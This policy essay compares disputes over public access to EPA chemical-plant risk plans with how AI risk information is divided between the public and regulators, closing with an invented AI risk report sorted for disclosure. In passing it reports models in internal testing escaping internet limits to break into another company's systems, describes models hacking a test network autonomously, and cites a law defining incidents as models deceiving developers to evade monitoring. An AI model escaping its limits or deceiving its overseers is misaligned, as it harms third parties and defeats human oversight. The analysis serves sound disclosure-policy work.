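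This went beyond the 2000 assessment in two ways. The Justice Department had studied the scenarios, which the 2017 rule would not have required plants to hand over. It had also worried mainly about a national collection that someone could search to compare plants, while under the 2017 rule people would have received information from one plant at a time. A single plant's file might still help an attacker, but the assessment only weakly supports that claim.

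### The six-mile limit

In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored the duty in a narrower form. Plants would have to answer requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the fence, provide the information in up to two other languages common in the area, and keep a record of requests for five years. They would also have to disclose certain safety recommendations they had rejected and give their reasons.

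EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are six miles or less. The limit works badly for the other 10 percent. If a plant's worst-case distance is 20 miles, a six-mile circle covers about 9 percent of its vulnerable zone, and people in the rest of the zone have no right to request information. They would face less danger than people next to the plant, but the rule excludes the most people around the plants whose accidents could reach furthest.

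On security, EPA relied on two studies of deliberate attacks on industrial sites. One, from 2021, documented 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. Excluding transport and pipelines, none was a terrorist attack in North America after the 1970s. EPA also concluded from the studies that available information had not contributed to crimes. That is hard to establish from a list of incidents, because investigators seldom publish what an attacker had read.

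EPA made a stronger legal argument when it proposed the rule in 2022, pointing out that it had restricted public access to its whole database of plans although Congress had restricted only the scenarios. It also noted that FOIA requires agencies to post a record online once people have requested it three times, if others are likely to want it too.

### What the data tool showed

EPA opened the RMP Public Data Tool, a searchable website with a map, on March 1, 2024. It did so as a policy decision and did not write the tool into the new rule. Users could find out:

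- the plant's name, address, industry and parent company
- the names of its listed chemicals, with links to safety data sheets, which describe each chemical's hazards and safe handling
- its program tier and the other federal rules that applied to it
- its accident history, including causes, harm on and off the site, and safety changes made afterwards
- yes-or-no answers about its emergency planning, and contact details for local emergency bodies

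This list comes from the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), a group of health, labour and environmental organisations. The tool left out all OCA information and any plant rankings derived from it, so users could not look up how far a release might travel or how many people lived within that distance. The coalition's list also doesn't include the quantity of each chemical, which DuPont's Arthur Burk had asked EPA to withhold in 1999.

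The tool made the six-mile limit nearly pointless. A plant could refuse to answer someone who lived 50 miles away, but that person could still read about the plant's chemicals and accidents anonymously on EPA's website.

The tool was also the only one of these measures that residents got to use. The 2024 rule doesn't require plants to start answering requests until May 2027.

### How EPA took the tool down

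On January 30, 2025, sixteen trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote to Lee Zeldin, the new head of EPA, asking him to shut down the tool immediately and start rewriting the 2024 rule. They argued that giving this information to anyone with an Internet connection was dangerous, and pointed out that more than 90 percent of the chemicals in the programme were also on a Department of Homeland Security list of chemicals that people might misuse.

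The overlap between the lists shows only that the chemicals are dangerous, which nobody disputes, and not how much the tool would help someone misuse them. The associations cited no case of anyone using the tool that way.

In March, EPA announced it would reconsider the 2024 rule. Zeldin claimed that the Biden administration had "ignored recommendations from national security experts", according to Mondaq's *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History*. EPA took the tool offline late on Friday, April 18, eleven weeks after the industry letter. The Lever's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reported the removal the following Monday.

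EPA gave very little explanation. The Lever's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* quotes agency spokesperson Molly Vaseliou as saying that EPA "is re-evaluating" the tool. A spokesperson for Coming Clean, a member of the coalition, thought EPA was following industry's lead. The timing is consistent with that view, but EPA did not say that the letter had prompted the removal.

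EPA could close the online tool so quickly because it had never been part of a regulation, so closing it required only a decision by the agency. Repealing the plants' duty to answer requests is taking years because EPA has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons.

The coalition wrote to EPA on April 24, asking it to restore the tool. The signatories included the United Steelworkers, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Paul Orum, who had argued for a national database before Congress in 1999. They wrote that the data were not security sensitive, as Congress and EPA had shown by deciding to make them public, and that removing them "would do nothing to improve security". They also repeated Orum's earlier argument for replacing the chemicals.

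The letter is only partly right to invoke Congress. In 1999 Congress left this information unrestricted, but it didn't find that an online map of every plant would be safe. EPA had changed its mind several times. The letter is more persuasive on the practical point that the tool cost plants nothing and saved EPA staff from answering requests one by one.

### Copies that stayed online

The data survived EPA's removal of the tool because the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) had copied the plans in late 2024, before President Trump returned to office. EDGI is a network of academics and other professionals who preserve federal environmental information. Its *Risk Management Plans* lets people read the archived plans and analyse the data on plants and accidents.

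The coalition built its own map. It had already been tracking chemical incidents from news reports, and in September 2025 it added the plants in the programme. The map shows how close each plant is to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. The coalition's list of what EPA's tool had offered doesn't include that feature, so the removal seems to have led to a public map that reveals more, in one respect, than the one EPA took down.

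Campaign groups also kept their copies of the plans online after 2001. The removal therefore does little to stop a determined attacker from finding the plans, since the copies are as easy for an attacker to find as for a campaigner. It is more of an obstacle for ordinary residents, who would probably look on EPA's website and may never have heard of EDGI. The copies will also go out of date, and EDGI's whole collection should be due for replacement by the end of 2029.

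### EPA's plan to restore the tool without its map

On February 24, 2026, EPA proposed to bring the tool back, make it part of the regulations, and end the plants' duty to answer requests. For each plant, the agency would publish the names of its chemicals, their safety data sheets, its accident history, emergency response information, and a list of scheduled emergency exercises. Users could search only by county or plant name, and there would be no map.

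Most of EPA's reasons support publishing more. In the Federal Register, the agency called the reading rooms an inefficient way to see information that Congress had chosen not to restrict, because they are few and rarely near the plants. It misstated the reading-room limit as ten plants a year, when the rule allows ten a month. The agency cited the Toxics Release Inventory as proof that the government can publish data on plants and chemicals without adding to security risks. It also noted that local emergency planning committees, the usual alternative, are often missing. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and 1,236 (about a third of the total) that were inactive or of unknown status.

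EPA also cited two reviews of research on preparing the public for emergencies. The later one, from 2025, found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and their intention to act. This is good evidence for teaching people what to do when a siren sounds, but weaker evidence for a database, because reading a list of local chemicals doesn't train people to respond to a leak.

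EPA expected the change to save plants $12.8 million a year. But that saving comes from moving the work to EPA, and plants would save just as much if the agency restored the map.

EPA gave almost no reason for dropping the map beyond a need to balance openness with security, and it admitted that it knew of no new data linking the release of plan information to crime. It mentioned the Justice Department's 2000 assessment only when recounting the 2019 repeal. Chernila and Pacenza, who wrote EDGI's comment on the proposal, nevertheless criticised EPA for relying on that assessment, which they consider outdated. The case for removing the map is even weaker than they suggested, because EPA offered no evidence for it at all.

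EPA claimed that a county search would be enough for anyone within six miles of a plant. That is true in the middle of a large county, but someone who lives on a county line would miss every plant in the next county, which covers about half of the area within six miles of them. In an industrial county, the search could return a long list of plants, and residents would have to work out where each one is because EPA did not promise to publish addresses.

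The same limits deprive residents of the most convenient feature but would hardly slow down an attacker collecting the data for the whole country. The United States has about 3,100 counties. At ten seconds a search, one person could search them all in about nine hours, and a simple computer program could do it unattended.

EPA also asked for comments on two alternatives. One was to run the reduced tool without writing it into the regulations, which would let a later administration close it as easily as this one did. The other was to keep the tool offline permanently. EPA acknowledged that this might leave communities and responders without critical information, and noted that it had warned in 2022 that withholding the data could violate FOIA.

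### The case for publishing less

The most detailed argument for secrecy came from Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny, two former officials of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They are visiting fellows at the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, but commented in their own names. They welcomed the end of the plants' duty to answer requests, but argued that EPA's database would be more dangerous than the arrangement it replaced because it would spare attackers from having to contact thousands of plants, which would take time and might attract attention.

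They wanted EPA to publish only the names of the chemicals and contact details for local officials:

| Information | EPA's tool, 2024–2025 | EPA's 2026 proposal | Bean and Kolodny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local emergency contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety data sheets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accident history | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheduled exercises | Not on the coalition's list | Yes | No |
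| Map | Yes | No | No |
| Worst-case distance and population | No | No | No |

Their best point is that the 2021 study of attacks counted only incidents that had happened, so it left out plots that the police stopped, such as the two that the Justice Department cited in 2000. They added that the fullest evidence on threats to chemical plants is secret, and that a CISA screening programme had regularly identified people with terrorist ties who were seeking access to high-risk plants. The public can't check how strong that evidence is. The screening cases also involve people trying to get inside a particular plant, who may have had no use for a national database.

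They also cited attacks on computer systems, including the one that led Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel for six days in 2021, and Iranian intrusions at water plants in Pennsylvania. These attacks show that hostile groups are interested in American infrastructure, but those who cited them acknowledged that none released chemicals and did not claim that the attackers had used risk management plans.

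Some of their other arguments fail. They wrote that a single search of the proposed database would return OCA information, but EPA had excluded that information from the database. They argued that the 1990 law behind the programme never mentions public access, but that law made the plans available to the public, which is why Congress needed a new law in 1999 to restrict the scenarios. They also calculated that EPA would have to put everything online only after 36,000 FOIA requests, three for each of 12,000 plants, but one request can cover the whole database, as two did after the 2001 attacks.

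A more practical worry was that plants would write less candid plans if they expected the public to read them. That could happen, but the tick-box format makes it hard to be vague, and people could still request the plans under FOIA.

### The case for publishing more

Twenty attorneys general, including those of New York and California, and the county attorney of Harris County, Texas, asked EPA to keep the 2024 rule and immediately restore the tool and its map. *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) argued that saving plants money did not justify limiting access to information that EPA itself had found important for reducing the harm from accidents. The comments called the proposal arbitrary and capricious, the ground on which the attorneys general would probably challenge a final rule in court.

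They also listed recent accidents. In August 2023 a leak at a chemical plant in Rockford, Illinois, injured five workers and sent a plume into the air. Neighbours smelled chlorine or bleach, but nobody publicly identified the chemical. EPA's tool, which opened seven months later, could have shown them which listed chemicals the plant held, if the plant was in the programme, but not which one had leaked.

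Chernila and Pacenza objected to the timing. EPA asked the public whether its changes to the tool struck the right balance, but it had taken the tool offline ten months earlier, so commenters couldn't try the features they were supposed to judge. The complaint was fair, and EPA could have addressed it by putting the tool back online for the comment period.

They also calculated that answering requests under the 2024 rule would cost the average plant $1,112 a year, and called this negligible compared with the revenues of companies that earn billions. The average is low even without that comparison. But many covered sites are small, and Bean and Kolodny noted that finding a translator could be a real nuisance for those with five or fewer employees.

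Their most quotable argument was that a release can't be catastrophic enough to attract terrorists and yet not catastrophic enough for people to need to know about it. But the security argument is that the same facts are useful to both residents and attackers. That is consistent with people needing to know, and the comment doesn't refute it.

### From scenarios to names and accident histories

In 1998 the FBI objected only to the scenarios, which included distances and population figures. By 2025 the industry associations were making a similar case against a website that contained no such figures.

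Bean and Kolodny acknowledged that the 2000 assessment covered only OCA information, but argued that its insights "apply more broadly" because an attacker can use any central, anonymous database to decide where to concentrate.

They added that many plants had treated similar facts as protected under the Homeland Security programme that lapsed in 2023. They also said that the 2000 warning came before large language models and automated data collection, which make it easier to extract useful information from public databases.

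The point about software is a good reason to reconsider the question, but it also weakens their own case for scattered disclosure. A program that can harvest a central database can also gather the same facts from company websites, news reports and private archives. Because a program doesn't need a map, the point about software also makes EPA's compromise look weaker.

Opponents of the extension reply that Congress restricted only the worst-case scenarios, and that this limit makes sense. The tool did not include distance or population, the two figures that most worried the Justice Department. EPA now cites the Toxics Release Inventory as an example of safe disclosure, which makes it hard to explain why a map of plants in the Risk Management Program would be dangerous.

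On the public evidence, the case against the tool is considerably weaker than the 1999 case against the scenarios. It still has some basis, because the tool put chemicals, locations and accident histories in one place for plants chosen for their potential to cause serious accidents. As in 1999, nobody seems to have measured how much that adds to what an attacker could already find.

### No final rule yet

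Comments closed on May 11, 2026. EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, and no court seems to have ruled on the tool's removal. In 2025 the agency expected to finish in late 2026, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda* (2026) lists a final rule for January 2027 alongside a review of the programme, though that entry may refer to a separate action.

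The 2024 rule is still in force. If EPA has not replaced it by May 10, 2027, plants will have to start answering requests for chemical information from neighbours within six miles. Those neighbours could then have the right to ask about a plant that EPA's own website still doesn't show.

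## How AI risk information is divided between the public and governments

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish safety documents and to send the state further risk information that the public can't see. New York will have a similar law from January 1, 2027, and the European Union has a voluntary code that also divides information between the public and officials. None of the three provides anything like a reading room, so the public can read only what companies put on their websites.

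### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), lists four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before offering a new model to outsiders, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents.

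The Act defines "catastrophic" as a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces the risk of such incidents, including risks from its internal use of its models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Act requires large developers to publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites.

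The law firm ZwillGen explains that every frontier developer's report on a new model must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. The public therefore has a right to the company's summary but not to the full assessment.

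The state also receives summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These may be the most important documents in the system, because a company has to publish a report only when it offers a model to outsiders. It can use a more powerful model in-house for months without publishing a report on it, and outsiders can't test that model. They can read the framework's general account of how the company handles internal use, but not what the company found.

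Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Each developer decides what to redact, whereas EPA withholds the same items for every chemical plant, so two developers could face the same risk and publish quite different amounts about it.

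According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a large developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if someone is in imminent danger. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may then share the report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, but not with outside researchers. The California Public Records Act doesn't apply to the reports, so campaigners can't get them through a records request, which is how campaigners planned to get the chemical scenarios in 1999.

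The public will get the state's anonymised annual report, starting in 2027. Anonymity is hard to provide when only a handful of companies are large enough to qualify. If the report gives enough detail for others to learn from an incident, many readers will be able to guess the company, but with less detail it may be little more than a count of incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally divided this information differently. The public would have seen a redacted copy of each developer's safety protocol, and the state Attorney General could have read the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved that bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's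 law. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

The two states now require identical frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will send their reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, instead of to the Attorney General. Large developers must also tell the department who they are and, if they are privately held, who owns them. They will share the cost of the scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

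New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days. If a company discovered an incident on March 1, 2027, it would have to notify New York by about March 4 and California by March 16. The public might not learn of it until California's next annual report.

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance reference, gives part of the definition of an incident. Incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt, so officials will hear about some near misses. This is a strength because a near miss can reveal a problem while there is still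 time to fix it.

New York's office can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It could perhaps use that power to make developers report in a standard form. Frameworks written in each company's own prose are harder to compare than the chemical plants' tick-box plans.

### The European code

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risks", such as help with chemical weapons or large-scale cyberattacks.

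Companies that sign this chapter give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safety measures or expose sensitive commercial information. Their first report on a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. EU officials must not disclose the confidential material.

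| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public can read | Safety framework and a report on each released model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| An authority receives | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports; a statement of identity and ownership | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
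| Authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or less if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |

Under the law as written, the European regulator learns more than the Californian one, but Californian law gives the public a firmer right to see some of the information. Europeans benefit from that right too, because the companies publish on the open web.

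### Federal proposals to override the states

Congress may replace the state laws before anyone knows how well they work. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft targets state laws on AI development and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

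Senate negotiators had their own draft by September. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

A federal law that overrode the states could leave the public with less information about AI risks, even if it made AI safer in other ways, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the laws that require developers to publish in the United States. New York has also prepared for federal rules that would coexist with its own. Its new office may accept them as an alternative standard for incident reports, so a company might not have to report the same incident twice.

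### The test network that two models broke into

Some of the most useful public information about AI risk comes from outside these laws. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest hacking test, an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Unlike in AISI's earlier tests, staff had not planted a weak route for the models to find.

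The public also learned what the runs cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't quite prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would still succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries. But at this cost, an occasional failure would hardly matter to an attacker.

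AISI disclosed the limits of the test, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones. But AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test showed.

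Testing a model with its safeguards off resembles the chemical worst case, in which the plant must assume that its active safeguards fail. It shows what the model could do, but not how likely anyone is to get the public version to do it. Fortune (2026) gives one relevant figure from September, when OpenAI announced that it would limit the release of Astra. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5 percent of inappropriate requests and complied with the rest, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

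OpenAI held back the more permissive version of the model. It planned to give that version only to approved security users, through a programme called Daybreak, and to keep monitoring how they use it. Restricting the model rather than its test score seems sensible, because a score against an invented company gives an attacker no real target, while access to the model without most of its refusals could help an attacker a lot. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the public version may turn away people who are trying to find and patch a flaw.

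The timing was less satisfactory. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release. In a document published on November 17, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest category. At launch, the public had only OpenAI's assessment, and a government body did not confirm it until two weeks later.

### Software flaws that maintainers haven't fixed

People who find a security flaw in software usually tell its maintainers privately and publish the details after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. AI developers have adopted this custom now that their models find flaws in large numbers. In September OpenAI said publicly that it was still "in the process of disclosing" two vulnerabilities to the maintainers. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found.

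Publishing how many software flaws have been fixed and how many remain lets outsiders see whether maintainers are keeping up, without telling attackers where the open flaws are. But a total can mislead if it leaves out severity. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that the preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, and that nobody disclosed how severe they were.

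Earlier testing of Firefox with a Claude Opus model had found 22 flaws, 14 of them high-severity. At the same proportion, about 170 of the 271 would be high-severity, but the proportion may well be different, because a more thorough search could turn up mostly minor bugs that the first one missed. Readers can't tell whether Firefox had a few dangerous flaws or many. Publishing the number in each severity class would have resolved this, and it's hard to see how that would have helped an attacker.

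This secrecy is usually temporary, unlike the FOIA exemption for the chemical scenarios. Once the maintainers release a fix, whoever found the flaw can publish the details, and other programmers can learn from the mistake. The custom works less well when nobody maintains the software any more or users are slow to install updates, because publication then exposes people still running the vulnerable software.

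### An encryption weakness that officials wouldn't name

In the third and most secretive case, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2, 2026, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It did not elaborate on the discoveries. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It and two other agencies also said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

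A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave journalists slightly more detail (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had published that Monday. He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether it involved quantum computers. He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". His agency had learned of it through classified channels.

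This is probably enough for most people. Someone with a bank account, for example, doesn't have to make any decisions that depend on the algorithm's name. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and said that people who use reputable services and keep their devices updated will get the new protection automatically. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has it.

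An organisation with old systems of its own is in a harder position. Suppose a company has 100 systems to convert and 10 of them use the affected algorithm. If it knew which algorithm that was, it could start with those 10. Without the name, it has to guess or rank all 100 by how sensitive their data is. But naming the algorithm would show hostile researchers where to look, and they might find the weakness before most organisations had switched. That is a stronger reason for secrecy than anyone gave for removing EPA's map of chemical plants, though the public can't check how easily others could repeat the discovery.

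The agencies tried to give advice that works without the missing facts. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), published on the day of the briefing, urges organisations to keep pace with faster developments in cryptography. Cryptographic agility means building systems so that their owners can quickly replace one encryption method with another, which is useful whichever method turns out to be weak. But the NCSC left its own timetable unchanged, and the highest-priority systems are still due to move by the end of 2030. An organisation that read both agencies' statements could reasonably wonder how urgent the problem was.

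Outside experts can't help much with that question. Cryptographers could study the attack that Anthropic published and argue about how serious it was. They have only the word of two governments for the secret discovery, and one of those governments heard about it from the other. The warning may be entirely right, but outsiders would have difficulty catching an error in it.

### Access for auditors and researchers

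One option is to let a few trusted outsiders see information withheld from the public, but the state laws do little to encourage this. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and a company that used none can comply by saying so.

The June House draft went further and would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Auditors with access to a company's full assessments could check whether its public summaries are fair, which people who see only the summaries cannot do. The value of the audits would depend largely on who chose the auditors and what they were allowed to publish. The Justice Department's report on chemical plants is a warning about both, because the department chose the plants in consultation with the industry and the report was secret.

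The EU code calls for companies to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, but exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise that researchers who test models in good faith would not be sued or have their accounts closed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favoured a safe harbour for such research.

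These proposals mostly involve testing models rather than reading what the company or the government already knows. A good tester can rediscover a danger independently, much as campaigners in the 1990s worked out chemical scenarios without the plants' help, and doesn't have to trust the company's account. But testers need time, money and access to the model.

AISI's work on Zero Energy shows how much privileged access matters. The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards off, and could then publish the result. Daybreak also vets outsiders, but it exists to let them do security work, and OpenAI decides who gets in. A company that chooses its own examiners may be tempted to exclude the most critical ones.

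A safe harbour would protect researchers who test released models, but it would leave one large gap. Researchers still couldn't read the summaries that developers send to California about the risks of using their models internally, because SB 53 exempts those from public records requests too.

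## Applying the chemical plant rules to an AI risk report

Sorting an invented AI risk report by the chemical plant rules helps show how much of those rules could apply to AI. Nobody seems to have tried this on a real report, so the sorting below is argument rather than evidence.

### An invented report with six items

Suppose a developer has a new model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Its full risk report contains:

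- the fact that the model has crossed the company's own danger threshold for cyberattacks
- an estimate that one attacker with an unguarded copy could do $2 billion of damage, with a scenario showing what kind of network would fail and how
- the safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, a filter, and staff who watch accounts for misuse
- a test score: with the safeguards off, the model broke into a practice network in 9 of 10 runs
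- the instructions and software tools that the testers used to get that score, when ordinary requests had succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs
- 30 unfixed flaws that the model found in other companies' software, and two unfixed ways around the developer's own filter

The Justice Department's 2000 assessment of the chemical scenarios can be summarized as four questions. Does the information add to what is already public? Can people read it anonymously? Can they search it and combine it with other data? Does its official origin make it more useful?

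An AI developer could share a risk report in five ways, each with an equivalent in the chemical plant rules. Open publication is like posting on EPA's website. A hazard notice is like the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, which warns people without giving details. Supervised reading is like the federal reading rooms, which are open to anyone who shows identification. The other two are access for vetted researchers and access for officials only.

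| Item | Adds to what is public? | Does anonymous reading add risk? | Does searching or combining add risk? | Does official origin matter? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed threshold | A little, once the model is on sale | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | Open publication |
| Severity | The scenario adds a lot | Yes, for the scenario | Yes, for choosing a target | Yes | Hazard notice; scenario to officials |
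| Safeguards | Their weak points add a lot | Yes | Yes, across developers | Somewhat | List in the open; performance under supervised reading; settings to vetted researchers |
| Test score | Yes, but it reveals no target | Hardly | A little | Yes | Open publication |
| Testers' methods | A lot | Yes | One copy is enough | Hardly | Vetted researchers |
| Unfixed flaws | A lot | Yes | One flaw is enough | Hardly | Officials and whoever can fix the flaw |

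Whether a claim comes from an official source matters most when readers can't check it themselves. Outsiders have to take an estimate of $2 billion in damage on trust, but anyone can test a way around a filter, so its source hardly matters.

### What the company should publish openly

Announcing that the model crossed the threshold carries some risk. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type is the "idea hazard", a general idea that is dangerous even without details. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to repeat it.

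This risk is small for a model on sale, because customers will soon find out what it can do. The people who defend networks also need to know at least as early as attackers. The choice is harder for a model that the company uses only internally, because outsiders can't test it and so learn something new from the announcement.

But internal models can harm outsiders too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, during internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if companies report only when they release a model, some internal uses may go unreported. Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger the announcement whether or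 not the company plans a release, perhaps after a few days for it to privately warn those most at risk.

The test score can also be public, because a practice network gives an attacker no real target and someone choosing between released models can try them. The company should publish the number of runs too, since 9 successes in 10 runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent.

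It should also give the lower score, 2 in 10. Attackers will learn from this that better methods exist and are worth looking for, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. But without both numbers, readers can't tell whether the danger comes from any customer or only from a skilled one.

### A notice about severity

The $2 billion scenario would let an attacker compare networks as targets, much as distance and population figures would for chemical plants. It should therefore go to officials and to the operators of that kind of network.

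Everyone else could get a short notice, for example that a model can now break into networks typical of mid-sized companies, that one attack could cost more than $1 billion, and that operators should take three named precautions by a certain date. The precautions would make the notice more useful than the bare warning from the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System.

A notice with no figure would probably be worse. During the 2000 rulemaking, one commenter warned that exaggerated estimates would replace the official ones and lead attackers to overestimate the harm from a release. The Department of Justice and EPA answered that the scenarios would still be accessible, but they proved less accessible than the agencies had predicted. A broad range such as "more than $1 billion" leaves less room for rumours and reveals little about how the damage would happen.

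Some specialists support dividing the information this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop favoured sharing the general lessons of risk models widely but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. This was the opinion of one workshop, which did not test the idea.

Officials would also need a right to see the scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's framework, in which the company says only that "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The evaluation gives the company a lower score because "aim to" and "may" commit it to very little.

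### Why safeguards need more protection than at a chemical plant

The Justice Department ranked safeguards as the least sensitive part of the chemical scenarios, but safeguards are more sensitive in an AI risk report. A filter may stop working once people know exactly what it looks for, whereas a dike holds back a spill even if an attacker has read about it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of disclosure that fit this problem. At the lowest level, a company gives a general list of its safeguards and the types of incident it tracks. At the next level, it adds measurements of how well the safeguards work. At the highest, it also shares details such as filter thresholds and the data used in safety training. The paper proposes these levels for outside evaluators, but they work for other audiences too.

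In the invented report, the list could go on the company's website. The measurements might show that the filter catches 99 percent of requests in one category and only 70 percent in another. Customers, insurers and reporters have good reason to want these figures, but an attacker could use them to choose the weaker category, so the measurements are the best candidate for supervised reading. If a reporter copied and published the 70 percent figure, attackers would get a hint but not a working method, and the company would have a strong reason to improve the filter.

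The thresholds themselves should go only to vetted researchers, who can check whether the filter works as the company claims.

### Methods and flaws are dangerous in themselves

A chemical scenario describes a danger at a particular site and doesn't explain how to cause a release, but anyone with a suitable model could use a copy of the testers' methods. Bostrom calls such specific information a data hazard and gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example.

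The reading rooms aren't suitable for disclosing unfixed flaws. Their limit of ten plants a month is based on the assumption that one plant's figures do little harm on their own and that the danger lies in the whole collection. But a visitor who memorised a single unfixed flaw could do as much damage as one who photocopied the page, so neither the monthly limit nor the ban on copying would help much.

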